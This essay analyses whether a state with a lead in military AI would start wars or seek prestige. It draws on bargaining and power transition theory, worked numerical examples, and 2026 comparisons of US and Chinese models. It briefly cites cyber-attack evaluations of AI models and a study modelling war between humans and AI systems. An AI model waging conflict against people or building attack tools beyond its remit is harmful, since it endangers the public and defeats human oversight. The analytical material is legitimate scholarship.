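# Would the first state with advanced military AI start a war or seek prestige?

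## What counts as a military AI lead, a war and prestige

A state has a lead in military artificial intelligence (AI) when it is ahead of every rival in AI and can turn that advantage into military strength. In 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leader in AI would become ruler of the world. Scholars of war, deterrence and status can probably say more than computer scientists about what a state would do with such a lead. The leading state might attack another state, make threats, set rules for other states, or show off the technology as earlier powers showed off battleships and moon rockets. It could pursue both war and prestige, or neither, and a frightened rival could also start a war.

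War means sustained fighting between armed forces. A cyberattack on a data centre, or a single night of air strikes, is a use of force that may lead to war. The difference matters because much of what a state that leads in AI could do to a rival falls short of war.

### Three levels of military AI

"Advanced military AI" can mean targeting software, a robot army or an AI that is better at weapons research than any laboratory. People who argue about a lead often shift between these meanings.

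The most modest kind of military AI lead is in targeting and decision-support software, which armies already use. In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to have algorithms sort through drone video. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group on AI in crisis bargaining describes later uses by Israel and Ukraine. Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems to find targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence and aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. A lead of this kind makes an army faster and better informed. It helped Ukraine retake a city but did not end the war, and nothing in these cases suggests that better targeting software alone would let one nuclear power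 overwhelm another.

Large autonomous forces would change more. The study group defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without real-time human supervision. A force of them might include uncrewed patrol boats, aircraft that share data and adapt together under one command, and drone swarms large enough to overwhelm an enemy's defences. Some of this equipment exists, but the group describes the large swarms as still mostly a prospect. Such forces let a state project power cheaply, without mobilising an army or risking many of its own people. The group concludes that this makes threats more believable but also creates new routes to unintended escalation. A lead in autonomous forces would therefore affect how much a state spends and how many people it loses in a war, as well as its odds of winning, and a government that expects few deaths on its own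 side may be readier to fight.

A state could also lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Such a state would lead by inventing weapons faster than its rivals. If AI could do the work of a country's weapons scientists, that country might pull ahead in missile defence, submarine detection, cyberattack and drones all at once. Only AI at this level could plausibly give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons, with acceptable losses. No state has gained such an advantage through AI, so the evidence about it consists of argument, forecasts and analogy, whereas the evidence about targeting software comes from wars.

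A lead in general AI is harder to separate from a lead in military AI than it was in 2018. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, covered only narrow AI, systems built for one task, because he expected those to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. Since then, as the Harvard group points out, companies have built general-purpose models that armed forces can adapt to many jobs.

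### Inventing first and fielding first

Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. Because the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, it saw the carrier as a way to give them spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which had thousands of uses and weren't tied to a single weapon. On his account, the gains go to whoever can afford an innovation and reorganise around it, and reorganising may be hardest for a force that already thinks of itself as the best.

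His machine-gun example also complicates the idea of being first, because the same technology can help or hinder conquest depending on whether the rival has caught up. The gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped to produce the stalemate of the First World War.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of some months is currently "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. That seems right for targeting tools and drone fleets, which need factories, training and doctrine. It is less convincing for cyber operations, where a model that can find and exploit a software flaw is useful almost as soon as it runs. The claim may or may not hold for AGI. An AI able to design weapons might also shorten the time it takes to test, build and adopt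 them, but factories would still have to make them, and much of the disagreement over decisive advantage is about how much delay would remain.

### What a leader can do with its advantage

The leading state can attack, using force to take territory, break a rival's army or wreck the rival's AI programme. It can also coerce, using threats or limited force to make another state change its behaviour. In *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) uses the title word for the central case, a conditional threat of force meant to make the target change what it is doing. Deterrence instead aims to prevent an action, by threatening punishment or making the action likely to fail. Coercion is more likely to fail than deterrence because a coerced state has to back down publicly, while a deterred state only has to stay where it is and can deny that it ever meant to move.

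A leading state can also use its advantage without threatening anyone. The Harvard group observes that small states that cannot afford to build their own models can license someone else's for military use, and it infers that China sees exports of AI technology as a source of leverage. A state whose software runs inside its allies' headquarters has influence over how those allies fight, and probably over the rules that everyone later signs. Militaries have also long served to reassure friendly states. Johnsen, in a study of American military power, lists reassurance with deterrence and compellence among the key roles of the US armed forces.

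A state that seeks prestige from military AI uses it for display. The political scientist Robert Art called this use of force "swaggering" and counted it among the four functions of force, along with defence, deterrence and compellence. *The Use of Force in the International System and its Contemporary Examples* (2023) applies the label to North Korea. Prestige is other states' shared belief that a state has admired qualities or superior power. It differs from status, which is a state's rank in a recognised order. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, the game theorist Barry O'Neill also distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation, which people confuse with it. A country with excellent military AI has quality. If other governments think its AI is excellent, it has a reputation. It has prestige only when each of those governments believes that the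 others think so too, and O'Neill argues that this usually requires a clear public line to cross, such as being first. In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, he holds that prestige gives a state perceived power within the group, so a government may seek admiration partly because it makes later threats easier to make.

Finally, the leading state can hide its capabilities. Secrecy suits a state planning a surprise attack, but also one that fears provoking its rivals or has a cyber weapon that works only until the target repairs the flaw. But a hidden lead cannot deter anyone or win prestige. *Modern Problems Require Ancient Solutions*, published by the Association of the United States Army, distinguishes military force, which an army uses, from military power, which works through an adversary's perception of that force. What a leading state chooses to reveal is therefore evidence of what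 it wants, but only weak evidence, because secrecy fits both aggressive and cautious plans.

A government could advertise a military AI capability while withholding the system itself. The American company Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

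### Wanting dominance, wanting war and provoking one

A state is dominant if no rival can successfully resist it on matters it cares about, whether or not it fights. Most of the confusion in this subject comes from assuming that a state that wants dominance wants war.

Arden and Brask are two invented countries with nuclear weapons, and Arden is well ahead in AI. Arden's government wants Brask to give up a disputed fishing zone and adopt Arden's technical standards. It doesn't plan to attack, because it expects Brask to yield once the gap is plain. But Brask's generals conclude that in three years Arden will be able to find every one of their missile submarines. Arden promises never to use that ability, but Brask can't hold future Arden governments to the promise, so it bombs Arden's data centres this year, while it still can, and war soon follows. Brask started the war and would not have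 done so without Arden's lead, even though Arden wanted dominance without fighting.

Brask began a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. Brask's trouble with Arden's promise is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. A preemptive attack is made in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Brask would have acted preemptively if it had seen Arden's bombers fuelling for a raid and hit them on the runway. A preemptive attacker may have only hours to try something else, rather than the months or years a preventive attacker has.

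Brask's submarines give it a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. As long as the submarines can stay hidden, Arden cannot attack Brask without suffering unacceptable damage, and Brask can tolerate being behind in AI. The danger of war grows if either government begins to doubt that the submarines can stay hidden, even if the doubt is mistaken.

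The example also shows the limits of what official language can prove. A government's declaration that it means to dominate AI reveals an ambition for rank or power, but it takes separate evidence to show whether that government would fight for its ambition, or whether a rival would fight to prevent it.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads China in general AI by roughly six to nine months, on most estimates that measure the gap in time. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, previewed in April 2026, about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it roughly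 level overall with an American model from the previous December. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Other reports compare performance rather than time, which makes the gap look trivial. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, gave a figure of around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These numbers and the estimates in months can both be right, because a few points on a test may take half a year to gain. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot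 AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Cyber ability is the closest public proxy for military use, and results vary by model and test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to the American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Fasano and colleagues, who work for one of Z.ai's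 competitors, judged that it had strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had announced only five months earlier.

None of this measures who leads in military AI, and no published number does. Both countries may hold back their best systems; a security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China runs models which outsiders cannot examine. American companies still make the top AI chips, but The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) quotes an academic who expects the contest to depend more on deploying frontier AI than on building it. Analysts at JPMorganChase think the United States is betting on the most capable models, and China on adoption, scale and putting AI into physical systems. Chinese law also compels companies to cooperate with the security services on request. If the carrier is a good guide, an American lead of seven months in models does not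 show which country would first field autonomous forces in large numbers.

The evidence therefore has to settle narrower questions than whether the leader would start a war or seek prestige. The first is whether the attacker would be the leader or a rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy. The second is whether the target would be a nuclear power, which can retaliate, or one of the majority of states that cannot. The third is whether the attacker would want land, a concession, the destruction of a rival's AI programme, or standing in the eyes of others. Evidence that leaders in earlier weapons bombed weak countries and left strong ones alone would suggest that an AI leader would attack weak states, while evidence that their rivals struck first would suggest that a rival would attack the leader.

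## Bargaining theory: when greater strength brings war and when it brings concessions

War uses up money and lives, and often destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of war on this puzzle. He argues that to explain a war, we have to show what kept the two governments from a bargain both would have preferred, and that pointing to a weak neighbour or a better army is not enough. This matters for a state with an AI lead, because most of the obvious reasons for it to attack are also reasons for its rival to give way.

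### A known lead brings demands

Suppose Arden and Brask, the invented leader and laggard in AI, dispute something worth 100 to each, and for now neither has nuclear weapons. Arden would win a war with a probability of 0.8, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 to Arden (0.8 × 100, less 10) and 10 to Brask (0.2 × 100, less 10). Arden will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 70, and Brask will accept any that leaves it at least 10. So any division that gives Arden between 70 and 90 is at least as good for both as fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

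If Arden and Brask had split the prize evenly before AI gave Arden its edge, Arden would now rather fight than keep only half, so its threat to fight is believable. Brask does better to give up some of its share than to resist. In Fearon's simplest version, one state changes the status quo, and the other must accept the change or go to war. If Arden knows Brask's costs of war, it takes 90 and Brask accepts. When both sides can see the lead, the model therefore predicts demands and concessions, which can be harsh on the weaker state even without fighting.

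The result holds only if the two sides can divide the prize and neither government prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of equal value. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold. States can pay each other or link one dispute to another, and he mentions mafia bosses who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if nobody can split the prize, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. States don't hold such lotteries, because the loser could still fight.

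Some concessions also weaken the state that makes them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Finland refused largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell, building on work by Fearon, shows that a state can give up such assets peacefully if each step changes the military balance only slightly. Sudden shifts are more dangerous. If the state making the demands also sets the terms, even a small jump can bring war. If the conceding state sets them, the jump has to reach 25 percentage points in the chance of victory when war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A leading state's demand that a rival shut down its largest data centres is therefore much more likely to end in fighting than a demand for a fishing zone, because complying would leave the rival weaker in every later dispute.

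### A lead that will not last

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of eleven periods, 1,100 in all, and a war in the first period would settle who gets it in all eleven. Arden would win a war in the first period with a probability of 0.8. Brask will have caught up by the second period, and Arden's chance will be 0.5 from then on.

War now is worth 880 to Arden, minus what the war costs it. If Arden waits, Brask can offer at most the whole prize, 100, in the first period. After that, Brask will concede only what Arden could get by fighting, which is half of the remaining 1,000 minus the cost of war, or nothing if that cost is above 500. If war costs Arden less than 500, waiting is therefore worth at most 600 minus the cost, which is less than war now, so Arden attacks. If war costs more than 500, waiting is worth at most 100, so Arden still attacks unless the cost exceeds 780, about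 seven-tenths of everything at stake.

Brask would gladly promise to keep paying after it catches up, but Arden can't hold it to that promise. This time the leader faces the commitment problem, which can arise without misunderstanding or hatred on either side. In Fearon's reading, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

The figure of 780 assumes that Brask makes every demand once it is equal and pushes Arden down to the value of fighting. War is certain in fewer cases under Powell's more general test, which assumes that Brask can credibly promise everything except what it could win by fighting. Waiting is then worth up to 600 plus Brask's own cost of war, and war is certain only if the two sides' costs total less than 280. What Brask could expect to win in a war, before costs, also rises by 280 between the first period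 and the second, from 220 to 500. Powell finds that, in general, bargaining must break down when power shifts in one period by more than the war would destroy.

The result of this test depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Suppose Arden's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as before, but by three percentage points a period over ten periods. Brask can now compensate Arden for each small loss as it comes, and war is certain only if the costs total less than 10. If Arden expects to keep its lead permanently, it has no decline to prevent by attacking.

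The same reasoning applies to a laggard. Suppose Brask has caught up and would win a war today with a probability of 0.5, but expects Arden's next generation of AI to cut that to 0.2. War now is worth 550 to Brask minus the cost of war. Waiting is worth at most 100, plus 200 minus the cost of war if that difference is positive. If Arden will make all the later demands, Brask attacks if war would cost it less than 450. Brask may attack even if it expects to lose. With a 0.3 chance of winning today and a 0.05 chance later, it would attack at any cost below 230.

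| Who is about to lose ground | Chance of winning now and later | War is certain if both sides' costs total less than |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, all at once | 0.8, then 0.5 | 280 |
| Leader, evenly over ten periods | 0.8, falling by 0.03 a period to 0.5 | 10 |
| Nobody: the leader keeps its lead | 0.8 throughout | Never certain |
| Laggard, all at once | 0.5, then 0.2 | 250 |

The table uses Powell's test. Above each threshold a peaceful bargain is possible, though the two governments may still fail to reach it.

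An AI lead can therefore cause either the leader or the laggard to start a war if that state expects a large, sudden loss of relative strength. A leader that is confident it will stay ahead can collect concessions year after year. But a leader that expects a rival to copy its systems within months has a motive to attack while it is still ahead, and a laggard that expects the leader to pull away has a motive to attack before that happens.

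Several assumptions in the example make war more likely. A war there settles everything permanently, with no guerrillas, rearmament or second war. Real victories are less final, and a strike on a rival's data centres might delay it by only a year or two. The attacker could also lose much less in such a strike than in a war, so the lower benefit doesn't rule it out. Both governments in the example also know exactly when the balance will shift, which nobody knows about AI. Brask can do nothing to slow its own rise, but Fearon points out that a rising state may do well to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, as European powers once allowed each other compensating gains in territory. In AI the equivalent might be a cap on computing power or shared access to the best models. A state can also try to signal restraint, and the model in *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that limited containment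 by the declining state makes such signals more believable. Finally, the losses from war in the example are smaller than the prize. In a nuclear war a state could lose its cities, which are worth more than anything it could win, so its losses could easily exceed 780 on this scale.

History partly supports this logic. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint toward Austria-Hungary in the Balkans once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

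A first-strike advantage produces a similar problem within days. In the earlier example, the two sides are dividing a prize of 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If Arden would win with a probability of 0.95 by striking first and 0.65 if Brask struck first, Arden needs at least 85 to hold back and Brask needs at least 25. Those add up to 110, so under any division of the prize at least one side gains by attacking. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. A cyber weapon that could blind an enemy's command network on the first day of a war, but would be useless by the second, would create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars outright, and he doesn't find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. He thinks they are more likely to narrow the range of workable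 bargains and make other problems harder to solve.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper than an endless arms race. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower didn't attack, but later governments could face the same choice if an AI race took a large share of national income.

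### When the two sides disagree about who would win

So far both governments have agreed on the odds. If Arden puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and Brask puts its own at 0.5, Arden will accept no less than 70 and Brask no less than 40. No division of the 100 satisfies both, because the total costs of war, 20, are smaller than the 30 by which their combined expected winnings exceed the prize.

According to Fearon, each side in a dispute knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. They don't simply share this information because each gains by misleading the other, either to get a better deal or to protect its plans. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how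 much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

Uncertainty about an opponent's resolve can bring war even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Say that Arden would again win the prize of 100 with a probability of 0.8, and that Brask's losses from war would be either 2 or 20, with equal probability. Only Brask knows which. Arden can ask for 82, which Brask would accept in either case, or ask for all 100 and face a war half the time. If Arden's own losses from war would be 20, asking for everything is worth 80 on average, so Arden asks for 82. If autonomous forces cut those losses to 10, asking for everything is worth 85, so Arden takes the risk. With full information, smaller losses from fighting would only increase the leader's demands, but they also make war more likely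 when the leader has to guess its opponent's resolve.

AI strength is unusually hard to judge from outside, though Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about what follows from this. Kreps notes that governments can count each other's missiles, but progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and commercial firms own much of it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run in it, and he expects the problem to grow as companies keep their best models for internal use. Spies in the leading laboratory would help. Public tests help less, since they give different estimates of the American lead. A government could also demonstrate a cyber weapon to show its strength, but it may then lose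 the use of that weapon.

A state with a hidden lead has a reason to fight that has little to do with the territory in dispute. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek out armed conflict to show that it is stronger than others realise. A small war against a weak opponent could demonstrate that strength in a way that an announcement could not.

Governments can also misjudge their chances in a war when neither side is hiding anything. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, argues that wars often begin when an aggressor expects to win quickly and easily, frequently because of new technology. Germany trusted its railways and its war plan in 1914. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and precision weapons to make the Iraq war easy in 2003. Putin may have expected Ukraine in 2022 to go almost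 as smoothly as Crimea had in 2014. O'Hanlon thinks AI is especially likely to encourage such hopes, because it speeds up attacks on command systems and could seem to let a state remove an enemy's leadership in a single attack. He warns that a partial advantage in AI would not make victory fast or predictable.

His examples show that the mistake is common among governments that started or expanded wars. They can't show how often a new technology leads to war, because he doesn't count the cases in which a state acquired one and stayed at peace. There is other evidence that governments handle military estimates badly. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, finds that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, especially when the process shuts out diplomatic officials or the leader has no combat experience. Fearon wrote in 1995 that a rational government should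 lower its estimate of its chance of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case of a government doing this in an international crisis.

### Whether openness would help

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race would be safer than a slow and secret one. She also expects AGI to help governments foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Her argument depends on governments being open enough to follow each other's progress, through published test results or the amount of computing power in use, and she concedes that a state that discloses alone could put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a tight race cut corners on safety and security. They also disagree about dates. Writing in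 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

The bargaining model supports only half of Kreps's case. Openness can resolve a disagreement about who would win, but it doesn't solve a commitment problem. In the eleven-period example, both governments know everything and still go to war, because Arden can see exactly what it is about to lose. Powell makes a related point about Britain, which spent years unsure how much Hitler wanted. It went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain and had concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

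Openness could still help, on the account Debs and Monteiro (2014) give in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a government may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and a rival that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence. Secret AI programmes fit this second case well. Deterrence is harder to apply to AI than to a weapons programme, since a state that gave up advanced AI to avoid an attack would also give up its commercial and scientific benefits. Openness would probably make a strike based on a false alarm less likely, but it would do less to prevent one if the alarm was justified.

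### If the prize is superintelligence

Delaney applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. He thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. Treaties restrain states because breaking them brings isolation, lost trade and lost allies. By definition, nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage in these ways, so no promise it made beforehand would bind it. Other states would have to trust its goodwill, so Delaney concludes they might have a rational case for attacking first. He calls this pre-emptive war, though it would usually be preventive.

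In the laggard example, if Brask's chance of winning will fall to zero rather than to 0.2, war is certain when the two sides' costs total less than 450, up from 250. Delaney adds that rivals would much rather accept the superintelligence than risk nuclear war if its owner could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth. He therefore suggests ways to make such promises believable, including better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties and an AI built to refuse if its own government asks it to help disempower other countries. Both would require rivals to trust the technology as well as the government, and a state that could retrain its AI in secret would still have a commitment problem.

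Delaney's estimate is the weakest part of the argument. One reader who had studied the question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because reliably destroying a nuclear power's ability to retaliate is so hard. Fearon argued in 2025 that nuclear powers would still be vulnerable to each other after AGI. Another reader expected rivals to see advanced AI mostly as a commercial product whose military uses grew slowly, and the arithmetic above suggests that gradual change is much less likely to provoke an attack. But even a mistaken belief that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could start a war, if a government thought it could still prevent that advantage with bearable losses.

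The model is also less useful for predicting what a state would do once it had such an advantage. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses it to study conflict between people and AI systems, and he notes that it stops being useful when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as people are when they step on ant-hills. The same limit applies between states. If Arden would win with a probability of 0.99 at a cost of 0.5 out of 100, it would accept no less than 98.5, and peace would save it almost nothing. Whether it then conquered its rival, ignored it or collected tribute would depend on what its government wanted, which the model takes as given.

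### Governments are not single minds

Fearon treats each state as one rational person who suffers all the losses from war. He acknowledges that this leaves out rulers who enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, include them in a bargaining model that compares the decision-maker's share of the winnings with his share of what the country puts at risk. If the two shares are equal in each country, and payments and treaties are enforceable, some payment will always prevent war. Suppose two equally rich countries are equally likely to win, war costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes a fifth of the loser's. Without a payment, a ruler wants war if his share of the winnings is more than twice his share of what his country puts at risk. If that is true of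 both rulers, no payment can prevent war, however accurate their information.

A ruler's winnings from war can include power or personal glory. A ruler who would become a national hero for winning the first war fought by AI may want that war even if it does his country no good, which is one way a desire for prestige leads to fighting. Jackson and Morelli also find that a country can gain by choosing a somewhat biased ruler, because a ruler who is keen to fight gets better terms from others. Powell adds that a government may go to war if victory would improve its chances of staying in office. The opposition would be better off giving the government the same advantage in peacetime, but cannot credibly promise to do so. Autonomous forces could strengthen all these motives by keeping casualties low.

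AI also makes it harder to tell who is acting for the state. Kreps notes that companies lead much of the most advanced work, that their timetables and incentives can differ from their government's, and that a rival could mistake a firm's decision for national policy. A bargain between two governments would achieve little if either could not control its own laboratories.

Even with a better model, whether war breaks out would depend a good deal on chance. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Analysts can use the theory to identify which kinds of AI lead are dangerous, especially one that is about to vanish or become overwhelming, but not to calculate the probability that a particular government would attack.

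## Power transition theory and how long a lead lasts

The bargaining model covers a single dispute between two governments and who gains by fighting. Another line of research covers how the relative power of all the great powers affects the chance of war. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that great powers are more likely to fight when the top two are close in power than when one is far ahead. If he was right, a state that pulled far ahead in military AI would make a war between great powers less likely, though its rivals might not like the terms of the peace.

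### Parity and dissatisfaction

Organski's power transition theory holds that the most powerful state builds an international order whose rules and norms suit it and its friends, so it has little reason to fight over that order. Weaker states that dislike the order can't overturn it. The risk of war rises when a large, dissatisfied country grows until it has a fair chance of winning. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler traced major wars to the different growth rates of the dominant state and its challenger.

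For the theory to predict war, the challenger has to be dissatisfied as well as strong. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war, and the usual explanation is that Americans accepted the liberal order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. That is plausible, but it tests the theory only if someone can measure dissatisfaction independently of whether war broke out. Jack Levy, reviewing a book by Steve Chan, a critic of the theory, notes that researchers have tried comparing countries' alliances and even the interest they pay on loans (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues 2020, *Roundtable XII-2*). Every measure has met serious objections, and most tests leave dissatisfaction out. Parity is more clearly defined, since researchers in this school say a challenger reaches it with 80% of the dominant state's power.

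### Two theories that disagree

Balance-of-power theorists expect nearly the opposite. In their view, rough equality keeps the peace because an attacker would suffer heavy losses and probably fail, while a state much stronger than its rivals attacks because it can. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of these theorists, attributed the motive to a lust for power. On this view, a big AI lead is dangerous in itself, and other states should band together against whoever holds it.

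The political scientist Dale Copeland points to cases that fit this theory poorly. Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when they were about equal, and so did two evenly matched alliances in 1914. But he also thinks Organski's school is wrong about which state starts the war. He argues that a rising state should wait, since each year improves its odds of winning and reduces the losses it would suffer. This holds even if the rising state mainly wants status, because a quick victory brings more status than a narrow one. The strongest military power, by contrast, has a reason to attack once it expects to decline. Its motive is essentially the commitment problem that a temporary lead creates.

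Copeland adds that a declining state among several great powers needs marked military superiority before it will risk a major war. If there are only two great powers, the declining one may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker one. War is more likely when the decline looks deep and inevitable, and that depends on the state's economy and potential for growth as well as its army. A state could have the best military AI and still expect to decline because its rival has more factories and engineers.

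Copeland argues that German leaders held back from both world wars until they saw Germany declining, and that the declining power brought on all seven of the major wars he examines from before 1900. He finds the same pattern in the main crises of the early Cold War. This fit may be too neat, because Copeland judged the cases himself and most great powers have been worried about some rival at any given time. The cases show that fear of decline often accompanies major war, but they are weaker evidence on how often a declining state stays at peace, because he chose wars and crises to study.

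### What the statistical tests found

Germany's strength is a problem for the idea that parity between two states brings war. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, Russia and France combined, and that in 1939–40 it was nearly twice as strong as Britain and France together. Woosang Kim offered a possible explanation. In a study of major wars from 1816 to 1975, he found that war was more likely when the two opposing coalitions were about equal in strength, rather than when the two leading states were. So the gap between an AI leader and its main rival may matter less than the gap between their alliances, which the leader widens if it shares its systems with allies.

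Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) combines a mathematical model with a statistical test that also counts support from allies. Equality has no special importance in the model, so a predictable shift in power should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's strength. A rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, gets little from the status quo and expects war to do it little damage.

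Kim and Morrow also doubt that power transitions directly cause the largest wars, since no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Transitions cause small wars, which grow when other powers join. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. An AI lead could matter here even if it never led anyone to attack a great power. Autonomous forces would make a small war look low-risk, and the leading state might start one against a weak country whose protectors then joined in.

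Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, extended the theory beyond the world's most powerful states. They treated the world as a set of local hierarchies, each with its own dominant state and possible challengers, and used unusually large military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction. According to Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, they decided which countries belonged to the same hierarchy by estimating how far each could project force, adjusting its strength for distance and for how many miles a day people could travel over the terrain. Among the major powers and the South American states they studied, war became significantly more likely when a challenger reached parity and when its build-up outpaced the dominant state's.

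That second sign would be hard to interpret in an AI race. Tanks have an obvious military purpose, but a country that doubles its spending on data centres may want better weapons, a richer economy or both.

Fogg's study, a student thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001, with more than 571,000 observations. He found that faster shifts in power made war more likely, and that the dissatisfied state did not usually provoke the war. Both results fit Copeland's theory and the bargaining model better than Organski's original account. The sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, because nearly all the observations are pairs of countries at peace, and only a handful of great powers have ever overtaken one another. Fogg's measure of power is a broad index that includes population, and nobody has tested the theory on a lead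 in a single technology.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the whole research programme on power transition theory using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test of whether a theory's revisions predict anything new or only protect it from bad results. They judged the programme progressive overall, with Lemke's local hierarchies as a good example, but saw signs of decay in its treatment of when the wars begin, who starts them and why.

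Two decades later Levy found the same gaps. Organski had said that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the dominant state, while Organski and Kugler said it attacks afterwards. Tammen and colleagues wrote in a 2000 book that overtaking gives the challenger its chance to attack, but reported a few pages later that war becomes less likely after it. Levy agrees with Chan that many great-power wars have happened without a transition and that many transitions have passed without war, though he points out that a transition could still raise the odds of war considerably. He treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining one as separate routes to war.

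On balance, the tests support the claim that two coalitions of similar strength are more likely to fight than two very unequal ones, though they don't settle which side attacks. There is also some evidence that fast changes in relative strength increase the risk of war.

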